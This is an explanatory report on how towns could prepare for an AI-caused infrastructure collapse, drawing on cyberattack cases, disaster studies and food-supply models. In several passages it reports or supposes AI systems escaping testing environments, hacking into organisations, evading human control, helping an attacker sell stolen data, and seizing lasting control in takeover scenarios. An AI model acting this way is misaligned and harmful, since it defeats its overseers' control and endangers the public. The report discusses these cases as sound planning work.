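# Which communities would withstand an infrastructure collapse caused by AI

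## What an AI-caused infrastructure collapse would be

An infrastructure collapse is a failure of electricity, supply chains or government so widespread or long-lasting that the usual outside help does not come. A storm that cuts a county's power for four days is not a collapse, because repair crews drive in from the next county. In an AI-caused collapse, artificial intelligence would do the damage, give people the means to do it, or leave them unable to stop it. No such collapse has occurred, but anyone responsible for a town, city district, island or region still has a practical reason to ask whether it could keep its people alive if those services failed, and whether it could rebuild afterwards.

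In 2018 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US government, studied a similar scenario: a power outage "beyond modern experience", with a cyberattack among the possible causes. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) recounts the council's concern about cascading failure, in which one service fails because another it depends on has failed. The council also admitted that little was known about how long different services could run without electricity.

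### Community, self-sufficiency, resilience and recovery

A community is a group of people who share a place and could pool supplies and decisions, such as a city district or a small island nation. Forty thousand commuters who live in the same postcode are not a community if they have no common store of supplies and nobody they would all listen to.

Self-sufficiency is the share of a need that a community can meet without goods from outside. It is measured separately for each need because a town may meet all of its need for calories and half of its need for water but none of its need for insulin, and an average would obscure that shortage. The share can also be overstated when local production depends on outside supplies. For example, a town that grows wheat with diesel, bought seed and imported fertiliser can sustain its harvests only while those supplies last.

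Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going during a shock and to restore the rest afterwards. This restoration, called recovery, starts as repair but becomes rebuilding if the factories that make spare parts have also stopped.

A hypothetical grain town of 5,000 people grows several times the calories its residents eat, but its water comes from a deep well with an electric pump, and it owns no generator. When the grid fails, the water tower empties and the taps run dry, so the town has almost no resilience even though it is self-sufficient in food. With a generator and three weeks of diesel, it could get through a three-week outage, but it would be no more self-sufficient, since the diesel comes from a distant refinery. If the grid stayed down and someone found more fuel, but the pump motor burned out in the fifth week, the town would not recover unless someone within reach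 could rewind or replace the motor. For a month, a port city with stocked warehouses, backup power and a repair yard might be more resilient than the town and better able to recover, despite growing almost no food.

### Routes from AI to collapse

An attack by people is the route with the most evidence. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security, told Skinner that AI tools have made more actors than ever able to find and exploit weaknesses, "potentially against hundreds of targets at once". The number of targets may matter more than the skill of any one attack, because a country has few repair crews and normally moves them to wherever the trouble is. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack (one that holds systems or data for payment) on the country's critical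 infrastructure by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected Cyberattacks Disrupt European Grocer Refrigeration as UK Warns of AI Risk* (2026).

A successful attack on the grid would not necessarily cause a collapse. William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Skinner that customers would be without power for "days or weeks" after a breach of some part of the grid. To cut power for months, attackers would have to hit many parts at once, destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or attack repeatedly. Brooking acknowledges that defenders also have AI tools but doubts that this stabilizes the situation, because each hurried repair can knock other systems offline. Brooking also expects that in a large attack, responders who cannot make repairs fast enough will take more systems offline as a precaution.

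Damage could also occur without an attacker. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little or no human direction, and one may break something real while pursuing its task. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies consider a version of this in which a swarm of agents escapes from an internal testing environment.

AI could also cause a collapse more slowly, through the loss of manual skills. As software takes over pumps, switchboards and warehouses, the people who knew how to work them by hand retire, and firms stop paying for manual controls. A software failure that once disrupted service for an afternoon then disrupts it for weeks. The evidence for this is thin and comes from cases without AI. When US officials halted flights nationwide for hours in November 2026, the Trump administration blamed trouble during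 an upgrade of ageing equipment. In 2022 guidance, the US cybersecurity agency warned that staff might have to run routine services such as payroll manually, or go without them, during a long cyber incident. These cases show that manual fallback matters but not that AI is eroding it, so this scenario rests mostly on argument.

If an AI acted against human control, the damage would continue after the first day. Repair crews could not expect a restored substation to stay restored, as they can after a storm, and the computers they use for the repair might also be compromised. US lawmakers have proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for advanced AI, but Curi notes that experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Many open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are already in circulation. Of all the routes to collapse, this one is the furthest from anything yet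 observed.

Government could break down because of any of these failures, or before them. A state that cannot pay its staff, reach its police or get people to believe its announcements has stopped governing, even if its buildings still have power. The United States had a mild case of such disbelief in November 2026, when a daylong Microsoft outage, the halt to flights and several technical failures at banks came within little more than a week. Officials found no evidence of malice or a common cause. Members of Congress from both parties asked for briefings anyway, and Skinner reports that one activist alleged a foreign attack, without evidence, and urged Americans to keep cash on hand.

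Nothing collapsed in this episode, but officials in Washington could not quickly settle in public what had happened, even with working phones. A mayor without phone service would know less, so a community should plan to act on which services have stopped, without knowing why, for at least the first few days.

### The nearest real events

On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, hackers made refrigerators and freezers warm up in hundreds of French supermarkets. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, reported early counts of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 in the Coopérative U chain. The Paris prosecutor later counted around 700 victims. RTL's *Mode dégivrage activé à distance, millions d'euros de pertes* (2026) put the losses in the millions of euros, and CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds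 of supermarkets* (2026) adds that the overheating started fires. Hackers had already attacked Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and 40 stores in Israel, through controllers of the same make, although Coopérative U's chief executive called the French attack unprecedented.

Three weeks later, early on Monday 2 November, a second wave of suspected cyberattacks hit supermarket fridges and freezers across Europe. Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis (2026), in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, report damage in countries including Sweden, Belgium, Luxembourg, Ireland, Italy and Estonia, with tons of food spoiled at a cost of millions of dollars. CircleID's *Cyberattacks on Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Spread Across Europe* puts the total at more than 100 stores. Over 50 of them were in Belgium, according to Martin (2026), in *Second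 wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*. A store manager in southern Sweden told a broadcaster that staff could not change the temperatures: "Heat is blowing into the freezers. Everything is ruined."

The damage to each chain was small, though. According to company figures in ABC News' *European grocery chains' freezers, refrigerators targeted in apparent cyberattacks* (2026), the attacks affected seven of Coop's more than 800 stores in Sweden (under 1%) and 15 of Carrefour's 700 in Belgium (about 2%). Every Carrefour store stayed open because the attack reached only a few units in each affected store. Shoppers who found the freezers empty could buy other food there or go to another shop.

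Repair times varied by site. In Athens, a technician needed two hours to regain control of a butcher's refrigeration unit, and the meat survived. In Belgium, the installation firm Sabcobel called out its technicians at 1 a.m., and they worked "all night and morning" to disconnect the affected units (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*). Sabcobel knew of around 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages. Disconnecting them ended the attackers' access, but a lasting fix required new software and physical changes to the equipment.

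Work on twenty units that night kept one firm's crews busy until the next day, even though they had working phones and fuel in their vans, and nearly every other shop in the country still had refrigeration. Had every freezer in Belgium failed, the food would have spoiled long before technicians reached most of it. The attacks crossed borders because shops in many countries had bought the same few makes of controller, and much of that equipment was old and no longer received security updates. A warning three weeks earlier protected only some shops. Most of Sabcobel's customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. Coop in Sweden had planned an upgrade for the same reason, but the attackers struck first.

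AI was probably not involved in the refrigeration attacks. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's cyber centre, told Chan and colleagues that "this wasn't an AI attack", and a vice president at the security firm Darktrace said that nothing in the techniques required AI. A day earlier, the Belgian cybersecurity agency's spokesperson had told Martin that the agency did not yet know whether AI was involved, and that it was seeing more incidents, "partly due to the targeted use of AI". Investigators have not publicly identified the attackers. The attacks therefore provide evidence about how food systems fail, but little about what AI does.

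AI reportedly played a part in a data theft that had come to light by early October. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, with reported breaches at two banks. A hacker allegedly used AI tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the attacker also asked Anthropic's tool Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. Curi cites the case to show how much damage one person can do, but stealing data does not cut off power or close shops.

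AI systems can also do damage without a human attacker. Chan and colleagues write that by November 2026, systems from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had drawn criticism after repeated disclosures that they had hacked into organisations and evaded human control. But a system that temporarily evades control is still very different from one that humans cannot stop.

Damage can stay hidden for a while, whatever its cause. Martin noted after the French attack that researchers at the security firm Claroty had shown that a compromised refrigeration controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. Nobody has established whether the October attackers used the flaws Claroty demonstrated. A town notices a dead pump within hours, but it may not notice an altered record or a wrong setting until something else depends on it.

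### What the AI companies are planning for

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. According to Curi, writing on 9 October 2026, they think the most likely event is a large cyberattack that shuts off financial services, internet connections, "or even power and water". Many industry insiders told her they expect a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

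The insiders' forecast gives a town council reason to prepare sooner, but it doesn't indicate what size of failure to prepare for. The insiders know the systems better than almost anyone outside, and their forecast has a date, so it can be checked against what happens. But they are unnamed, and "a major event" could mean two days without card payments in one country or a month without water.

The companies expect a public and political revolt, and they are preparing mainly by racing to educate members of Congress so they can shape the laws that would follow. Curi reports no company plans to keep residents supplied with water, food or medicine. That work would fall to utilities, public authorities and the communities themselves.

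### Evidence from other disasters

No AI-caused collapse has happened, so any judgement about which communities would last has to draw on three other kinds of evidence. The first is disaster sociology, which records how people treat one another when services fail, though mostly in places where the rest of the country still functioned. The second is a smaller set of cases in which places lost electricity, imports or effective government for months or years, from causes such as storms, wars and embargoes. These cases come closest in length, but goods or money from elsewhere usually arrived in the end. For a worldwide collapse, with nobody left outside to help, researchers have only the third kind, models of how much food people could grow, store and move after a catastrophe. No one has been able to check the results of these models against an actual event.

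## Choose the failure to prepare for

A town has to decide which failures it is preparing for before it buys anything. A generator and three weeks of diesel would get it through a three-week blackout but would be almost useless in a two-year one. The cause of a failure matters less than its effects, since a pump without electricity stops working whether a criminal, a storm or an AI agent cut the supply.

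### Four questions about any failure

Recovery time depends partly on whether the failure destroyed equipment or only disabled its software. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (Harry and Gallagher, 2017) describes a Ukrainian power company whose breakers hackers disconnected, cutting off thousands of customers. An open breaker still works and someone can close it, but a replacement for a burnt-out transformer has to come from a factory, which can take far longer. The two kinds of damage can overlap, because software that runs a machine can also wreck it. The lasting fix for the supermarket refrigerators hacked in 2026 needed physical changes as well as new software.

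How much help a town can get depends on how far the failure spreads, because it can borrow crews, fuel and flour only from places that still have them. If one region has failed, the rest of the country can help. If the whole country has failed, help has to come from abroad, and foreign governments may hold back supplies in case their own systems fail next. In a worldwide failure, no outside help is available.

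How long people can wait for repairs depends on their local stocks. Ten days is short for a household with a month of food and very long for a dialysis patient. Repairs take longer when the failure is more widespread, because each crew has more sites to fix. A substation that one crew could fix in two days will wait two months if that crew has thirty others to fix first. Crews also tire. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in 2022 that a prolonged response could leave staff exhausted and resources stretched, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

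Repair time depends on whether the attacker remains active. A gang that keeps coming back slows repair until defenders shut it out. If the attacker is an AI that nobody can stop, repair has no end date, and estimates based on storms or ordinary hacking are of little use.

### Four classes of failure

If the questions about damage and the attacker have two answers each, and those about width and time have three each, there are 36 combinations. That is far too many for a town to plan for, but many call for the same preparations. Destroyed equipment affects residents mainly by lengthening the repair, and width affects them mainly by determining who can help. That leaves three questions: how long residents must cope, whether help can reach them, and whether the attacker ever leaves.

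| Class | Width and length | Outside help | What residents would live on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short regional outage | One region, for days to weeks | Available from outside the region | Stocks, until crews and deliveries arrive |
| Months-long national outage | One country, for longer than ordinary stocks last | Possible from countries that still function | Rationed stocks, local produce and whatever imports get through |
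| Year-long global loss | The world, for a year or more | None | What people nearby can grow and make |
| Lasting control by a hostile AI | Any width, for as long as the AI stays in control | Only what the AI allows or overlooks | Unknown |

Year-long global loss includes what researchers call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a worldwide electricity failure that stops most industry. The fourth class applies only when the AI keeps acting against humans and they cannot stop it. Weekly attacks by humans are a reason to expect a longer outage, but they do not form a separate class.

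Some failures fall between the classes, and a planner can then pick the class whose preparations would be enough. For example, a region might lose power for eight months while the rest of its country works normally. Its stocks would run out as in a national outage, but help would be closer, so a plan for a national outage would cover it. If software failed worldwide and technicians repaired it in three weeks, no outside help would come, but a town with a month of supplies could wait it out.

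The four classes are for planning in advance, because they may look the same on the first day. The following weeks bring better evidence, such as radio reports that distant cities have power, deliveries resuming, or restored services failing again. Until then, a town does well to ration as though the failure will be long. Ten days of unnecessary rationing causes some hunger and complaint, but a town that eats normally for the first ten days of a long outage cannot get that food back.

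### The US severity scale

The US government rates cyber incidents on its own six-level scale. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which the Department of Homeland Security issued in 2016 and CISA now maintains, describes the scale as a way for federal agencies to agree on how severe an incident is, how urgently to respond, how senior the officials in charge should be and how much to invest in the response.

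Level 0 (white) is for an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event. Levels 1 to 4 depend on the likely harm to public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. Harm is unlikely at level 1 (green) and possible at level 2 (yellow). Officials expect a demonstrable effect at level 3 (orange) and a significant one at level 4 (red). Level 5 (black) is for an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Officials call an incident at level 3 or above "significant" and may form a special group to coordinate the federal response.

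None of the levels specifies a duration. A five-day blackout across several states and a year-long global loss could both be rated black, although a community would need bottled water to get through the first and a harvest to get through the second. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* come closer to measuring duration by rating "recoverability" separately, but the categories record whether the recovery time is predictable and whether recovery needs extra resources. A predictable two-day repair and a predictable two-month repair could get the same rating.

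In its draft update of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), CISA describes the scale as a qualitative baseline for discussion and tells users to consider an incident's scope and size as well. It lists a national scoring process among the work still to do. The draft covers only the cybersecurity side of the response and leaves the effects on people and physical infrastructure to other processes, so a mayor would need to find advice on water elsewhere.

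Harry and Gallagher, of the University of Maryland, object that without a standard method, different officials could rate the same event at different levels. In their example, the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures might be level 1 to someone who saw only the company's losses, but level 3 to someone who saw an attack on free speech. It might have reached level 4 if it had led to American military retaliation and a North Korean response. They also point out that a scale for rating events after they happen doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for.

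Harry and Gallagher instead score an event's scope, magnitude and duration from 0.2 to 1 and multiply the three scores. In 2012, hackers disabled 35,000 administrative computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, most of them for more than a day, without affecting production. Harry and Gallagher score that attack at 0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 0.48. The defacement of a Romanian football website for a few hours gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. Two people who reach different totals can see which score they disagree about. But the method is too coarse for a town's purposes. The highest duration score covers everything from "weeks to indefinite", so a six-week failure gets the same duration score as a two-year one. The method also measures the disruption to an organisation but not the effects on the people who depend on it.

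### Is it useless to prepare for a hostile AI?

The value of local preparation is most doubtful if a hostile AI has taken lasting control. People in a refuge survive by staying hidden or by holding out until the danger passes, and a sufficiently powerful AI could prevent both. It could search satellite images for smoke, cleared fields and warm roofs, and compare them with years of phone and purchase records. Government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food (Beckstead, 2015, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*), while an AI that controlled power stations and factories might keep running indefinitely.

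Such an AI might not have to look for survivors. If it covered farmland with industry, or polluted the atmosphere with exhaust from its factories and rockets, harvests would fail even on farms it had never detected. A bunker built for nuclear war might also fail to protect people if an AI started the war, because the AI might still be there when they came out.

All of this assumes that the AI has complete control. It might instead control communications but not mines, farms or the manufacture of spare parts, or it might still be fighting governments and other AIs for control of these. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, an online forum post, argues that an AI that wanted to disempower humans would not need to kill most of them, because it could destroy or take over their institutions and infrastructure. The writer considers war, civil unrest and broken supply chains more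 likely than an attempt to kill everyone. Many people would then be alive but without deliveries, and a well with a hand pump would be very useful.

An AI might also be indifferent to people in remote places. Hunting down every household would take machines and energy it could use elsewhere, and a village without computers would be little threat to it. But this is weak protection, because an indifferent AI would leave a valley alone only until it had a use for the land. It could then kill the people there without hostility, as people kill ants when they build a road.

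In a more hopeful case, someone eventually stops the AI. The damage would then be an ordinary national or global failure, which people with food and water would have a better chance of outlasting. But stopping the AI might prolong the outage. If the AI had spread through the computers that run the grid, operators might have to shut them all down and reinstall their software from trusted copies.

None of these replies explains how a village could survive an AI that had full control and wanted everyone there dead. They do give reasons to think that a partial takeover is possible, and the useful preparations for that are the same as for a failure lasting months or a year. Nobody has evidence for how likely partial control is compared with full control. A town can still plan sensibly if it assumes that its stores would make almost no difference under full control and chooses them for the failures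 in which they would help.

### Refuges and remote farms

Beckstead reached a similar view of AI while studying the broader question of whether specially built refuges would help civilisation recover from a global catastrophe. There is special reason to build a refuge only if a catastrophe will occur, the people inside will survive it, and they will then be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not.

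Beckstead thinks refuges would make little difference in most catastrophes. Runaway AI is an "overkill" scenario, in which the people in the refuge would probably die too. Earthquakes and hurricanes are "underkill", because they leave more than enough people and resources elsewhere. Climate change does damage that lasts too long to wait out. Some existing facilities and communities could also serve the same purpose as refuges. Swiss communal bunkers have room for the country's whole population and 4.5 months of food, American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live without modern infrastructure.

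That leaves global food crises and social collapse as the cases where a refuge looks more promising. Even in these, it would add little to the world's total food, population or skills. Its isolation might help in a famine, when dividing the food equally could leave everyone with too little to survive. A refuge might also be better coordinated than the scattered survivors outside, since its food, tools and people with the right skills would be in one place. Beckstead thinks these benefits deserve more study, but guesses that adding to general stocks of food, skills and equipment would do more good.

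A town cannot simply adopt these conclusions, because Beckstead was asking about the recovery of civilisation. A hurricane is underkill by that standard even if it destroys a town, but the town's residents would still want stored water. Beckstead's point about coordination applies more easily, because a town already has people, tools and some supplies in one place and can work on organising them. The paper's only argument about AI is a brief one, that a powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying survivors. That argument depends on an assumption about how capable the AI would be, and much of the debate is about whether to accept that assumption.

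Survivalists are more optimistic about hiding. In SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, the site's founder imagines a takeover in twelve days. The AI escapes on day 1, controls nearly all surveillance systems by day 3, and attacks the infrastructure of uncooperative countries on day 9. The founder says the process could also take years, or minutes. He thinks the worst place to be is an internet-wired apartment in a big city, and the best is an off-grid farm or ranch with spring water that flows downhill to the house. He advised readers that the spring and summer of 2026 may be their last chance to move to a lightly populated farming region.

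The advice makes some sense as protection from infrastructure attacks. Spring water needs no electric pump, and a household that grows its own food is less dependent on deliveries. The advice is much less convincing as protection from the AI, which in the founder's own scenario has had nearly all the world's surveillance systems for six days before those attacks begin. A farm without an internet connection still appears in satellite images and land records. The farm prepares people for a months-long national outage or a year-long global loss, and is best judged on that basis. The suggested deadline of summer 2026 also passed without an AI takeover, and anyone who moved because of it may have to maintain a farm for many years before any collapse.

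### Probability times the gain from preparing

Preparations for a collapse can save lives only if normal life breaks down but not everyone dies. People who disagree about preparing therefore often disagree about how likely that is.

One reply to the forum post dismisses survivable AI-caused collapses as too unlikely to plan for, though the commenter keeps some preparations for ordinary disasters. The commenter expects AI to be either not that dangerous or lethal however people prepare. If AI could collapse civilisation without causing extinction, and developed relatively slowly, the commenter would expect plenty of time to get ready. The refrigeration attacks are a small reason to doubt that warning would be enough, since three weeks' notice protected only some of the shops.

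A planner can turn the disagreement into a sum. For each class of failure, the gain from preparing is the share of residents who would survive with the preparation minus the share who would survive without it. Multiplying that gain by the probability of the class, and adding the results for all four, gives the expected gain:

Expected gain = sum over the classes of (probability × gain in survival)

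Consider a town of 10,000 people planning for the next ten years. It is choosing between stores (three months of staple food and a water supply that works without the grid) and growing (seed, hand tools and training in local crops). All the numbers below are invented to show the method. Suppose a months-long national outage has a 2% chance of happening in those ten years, and that 70% of residents would survive it without preparation and 90% with the stores, a gain of 20 percentage points. The stores would then save an expected 0.02 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 40 lives.

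| Class | Invented probability | Invented gain from stores | Expected lives saved by stores | Invented gain from growing | Expected lives saved by growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short regional outage | 20% | 0.1 points | 2 | 0 points | 0 |
| Months-long national outage | 2% | 20 points | 40 | 5 points | 10 |
| Year-long global loss | 0.5% | 10 points | 5 | 30 points | 15 |
| Lasting control by a hostile AI | 2% | 0.5 points | 1 | 0.5 points | 1 |
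| Total | 24.5% | | 48 | | 26 |

The remaining 75.5% is the chance that none of these failures happens in a decade, in which case neither option saves anyone. On these numbers, stores are better than growing. Most of their value comes from the national outage, although a short regional outage is ten times as likely.

The probability of a hostile AI barely affects the choice. If it rose from 2% to 20%, and the probability of a decade without a failure fell by the same amount, each option would save nine more lives and stores would still be ahead by 22. The probability of a year-long global loss matters much more, because growing would save more lives than stores once that probability passed 1.6%. The commenter's view has a larger effect on whether to prepare at all. If the national outage and the global loss were each a tenth as likely as in the table, the expected benefit of the stores would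 fall from 48 lives to about 8.

For a hostile AI, the result depends most on how much preparation improves the chance of survival. If it raised survival by 20 percentage points, as it might if the AI had only partial control, that row would show 40 lives saved instead of one. Someone may therefore think a hostile AI is likely and still see little point in preparing for it, while someone who thinks it less likely but survivable may see good reason to prepare.

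A planner would not know any of these numbers precisely and should try a range for each. If stores remain the better option throughout the plausible range, there is no need to argue further about the exact probability. A town that wants both options cannot simply add the two totals, because some residents would survive with either. The sum also leaves out costs and any effect on prevention. The forum post's writer hoped that visible preparations would convince others that the threat was serious, but worried that they might have the opposite effect, because many people associate preppers with conspiracy theories.

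### Common mistakes

People tend to plan for the case they can picture best. Each step added to a detailed story, such as SurvivalBlog's twelve days, makes the whole story less likely, even though it can seem more likely because each step leads naturally to the next. If each of twelve steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 7% chance of happening.

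Headlines can mislead in the same way. Harry and Gallagher collected 668 disruptive cyber events from news sources between January 2014 and August 2016. In 96% of them, attackers defaced websites, hijacked accounts or blocked access to online services. Only seven were physical attacks on equipment. The collection was not a representative sample and predates today's AI tools, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of a serious attack now. But it shows that a count of "cyberattacks" is a poor measure of the danger to a town's water. Harry and Gallagher also warn against dismissing the danger, because they think an attack could plausibly shut down a major city's electricity for days.

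Planners can avoid depending on a single scenario by starting with the loss of a service. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations should ask how they would operate with degraded service, and then with none. A town can ask both questions about its phones or its water without deciding who attacked them.

Another mistake is to assume that outside help will come. In the 2016 plan, the Department of Homeland Security paired the black cyber level with the highest level for physical disasters. At that level, the response needs an extreme amount of federal assistance, for which "the capabilities to support do not exist at any level of government". Some help might still arrive, but by the government's description it would not be enough.

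Assuming that no help will come is also dangerous. A town that does so may block its roads to strangers and turn away a repair crew, or keep dialysis patients at home during the one week when an ambulance could have taken them to a working hospital. A town can ration from the first day and still keep a road open, staff a radio and update a list of the patients who should leave first.

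## Work out which services stop and when

A town can start by assuming that the power grid has failed, whatever the cause, and asking how long every other service could run on the stocks and backups already in place. That length of time is a service's autonomy time. A hospital may have power until its generator runs out of diesel, and household taps may run until the water tower empties. Everything that needs mains water then starts using up its own stocks, and outages spread from one service to the next in a cascading failure.

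Some services stop almost at once and others take weeks. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* calls a dependency tight if the second service fails within 24 hours of the first, and loose if it takes days or months. Phone networks depend tightly on electricity. Grid repair depends more loosely on phones, fuel and road transport, but crews need all of them to order and move replacement parts, so a long blackout can prevent the repairs that would end it.

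Because so little was known about autonomy times, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's 2018 report recommended regional exercises to find the second- and third-order failures that appear as backups run out. For example, a water plant may stop because its generator has no diesel (second order), and a hospital may then close because it has no water (third order). The water company can check how much diesel it has, but it may not know whether its fuel supplier can pump more without the grid. General figures for autonomy times are only a starting point, so a town has to check its own tanks and batteries.

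### The first hours

New York City lost power at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003, in a blackout that affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada. Full power returned to the city the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003* records that all 11,600 city traffic signals stopped working. Lifts stopped with people inside. The pumps that raise drinking water in buildings of more than six floors also stopped, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Upper flats can therefore lose water at once, even if the street mains still have pressure.

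Phone service lasts a little longer. Many mobile masts have batteries that run for a few hours, after which even a fully charged phone can't make calls. Mobile phones failed during part of the New York blackout, and ambulances took longer to arrive, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. If a town hasn't told its residents to save water before the masts fail, it will need another way to reach them.

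Card terminals and cash machines need both power and a data connection. A small shop usually has no backup for either, so its autonomy time for card payments is zero. It can keep selling for cash if someone is willing to add up by hand, but in New York most food shops and pharmacies closed.

A filling station without a generator also has an autonomy time of zero, even with a full tank. The *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment Chapter 06* describes how stations could not dispense petrol after Superstorm Sandy hit New York in 2012 because their pumps had no power, which led to rationing and long queues. Losing the pumps affects every generator in a town, since most will need refilling within days.

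A sewage failure may cause trouble sooner than a water failure. In flat or low-lying districts, electric pumps lift wastewater towards the treatment works. Residents keep producing wastewater for as long as their taps run, so if the pumps stop, the chamber beneath each one fills within hours and sewage backs up into streets and basements or overflows into a river.

Standard US food-safety advice is that, without power, a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48. People who know this can eat the refrigerated food first and leave the freezer shut. The same limits apply to much of the fresh food in shops, so a town may have a surplus of meat and milk on the first evening and a shortage by the end of the week.

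Hospitals have the best backups of any service in most towns. US accreditors ask them to plan for 96 hours without outside support, but don't require them to store 96 hours of fuel. Generators also supply only power. A hospital may have to cut services or close if it loses water or communications, according to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Studies suggest that diesel generator capacity is both insufficient and "a highly unreliable substitute" for grid power, according to *What are cascading disasters?*.

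### The following days and weeks

Water service can continue when the power fails. When Typhoon Faxai struck the Tokyo region in September 2019, about 934,000 households lost power but only 140,000 lost water. Many waterworks evidently had working backups or sat high enough to supply homes by gravity. Even so, full restoration in Chiba Prefecture took about two weeks, and Yang and colleagues report that more than half of the affected households there could not carry on daily activities such as cooking and washing.

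Food deliveries depend on nearly every other service. A supermarket orders stock over the internet, a warehouse picks it with powered equipment, and a driver brings it in a lorry that needs diesel. Ivanov (2022), in *Blackout and supply chains*, warns that a long blackout can be fatal for production, logistics and retail operations. In 2008, an ice storm cut power across a wide area of southern China and disrupted water, railways, medical services and supply chains. Food ran short and prices rose in 11 provinces. About 5.8 million people travelling home for the Spring Festival were stranded at railway stations, many of them far from their own kitchens.

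After a few weeks, services can also stop for lack of things that towns rarely count as stocks. Waterworks need chlorine, generators need oil filters, and the people who run both need food and sleep. A generator that ran through the first weekend may break down in the third week, when no one can phone the warehouse that has the nearest spare part.

### How a long outage would reduce the food supply

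In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) tried to calculate how much less food people would get as an outage went on. They built a system-dynamics model, which simulates how stocks change as goods flow in and out. For example, if a warehouse holds ten days of food and keeps sending out the usual amount but receives only half its usual deliveries, it loses half a day's food every day and is empty after 20 days.

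The model combines five infrastructures: the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transportation and the human workforce. A flour delivery depends on all five, because the mill needs electricity, the lorry needs diesel, the order goes over the internet, the road has to be open, and someone has to drive. When the grid fails, the supply falls in stages. The mill stops immediately, but the lorry can run until its fuel is gone, and the driver may keep working until there is no fuel to get to the depot or no food at home.

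Blouin and colleagues tested the model on the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019, when much of the country lost power for days at a time. They judged its predictions accurate enough to use it for worse events, then applied it to two American disasters.

In one, a large cyberattack severely damages the US grid, and recovery takes a few weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but Blouin and colleagues conclude that everyone could probably still get enough calories if food were distributed equitably. Of the two cases, this one is closer to the event that AI company insiders expect.

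In the other, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse hits most of the continental United States. The pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground, and it can damage electrical equipment. Recovery takes a year, and famine could follow.

The first result depends heavily on the assumption that food is distributed fairly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country still has 2,100 kilocalories a day for each person, which is roughly enough. If a fifth of the people get 3,500 each, because they live near a warehouse or have cash at home, the others get only 1,750 each. Four-fifths of the country would then go short, although the average had not changed. A town at the end of a long road could be among them, so a national total that looks sufficient is a poor guide to how much food will arrive there. Equal shares would also require somebody to count the food,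 move it and persuade people to accept the ration, without reliable phones or fuel.

Venezuela is a sensible place to test such a model because the blackouts were national and people had to get food without power. But the outages lasted several days, so they cannot show whether the model is right about the ninth month. A shortage that takes half a year to develop, such as a lack of spare parts for lorries, would hardly have appeared. Blouin and colleagues call their work a first attempt to quantify how food availability worsens over time, and have published the model so that others can try it on different catastrophes. For a planner, the contrast between months and a year is more useful than an exact date when food would run out.

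### Deaths in shorter outages

Studies of real outages give a better idea of who dies first. Official death counts are usually too low because they leave out people whose heart or lung disease became fatal during the outage. Epidemiologists instead estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect from past records.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated the number of extra deaths during New York's 2003 blackout by fitting a statistical model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% during the blackout, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) of 28% to 287%. Deaths from disease rose by 25% (12% to 41%). Together, these increases came to about 90 extra deaths. The city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide.

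Accidental deaths rose by the larger percentage, but most of the extra deaths were from disease. Fox News attributes 12 to accidents, 38 to cardiovascular conditions, three to respiratory problems and 37 to other illnesses. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, which lists stairs, slow ambulances and closed pharmacies among the possible reasons. Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, with no dip, so the extra deaths were not only among people who would have died within days anyway.

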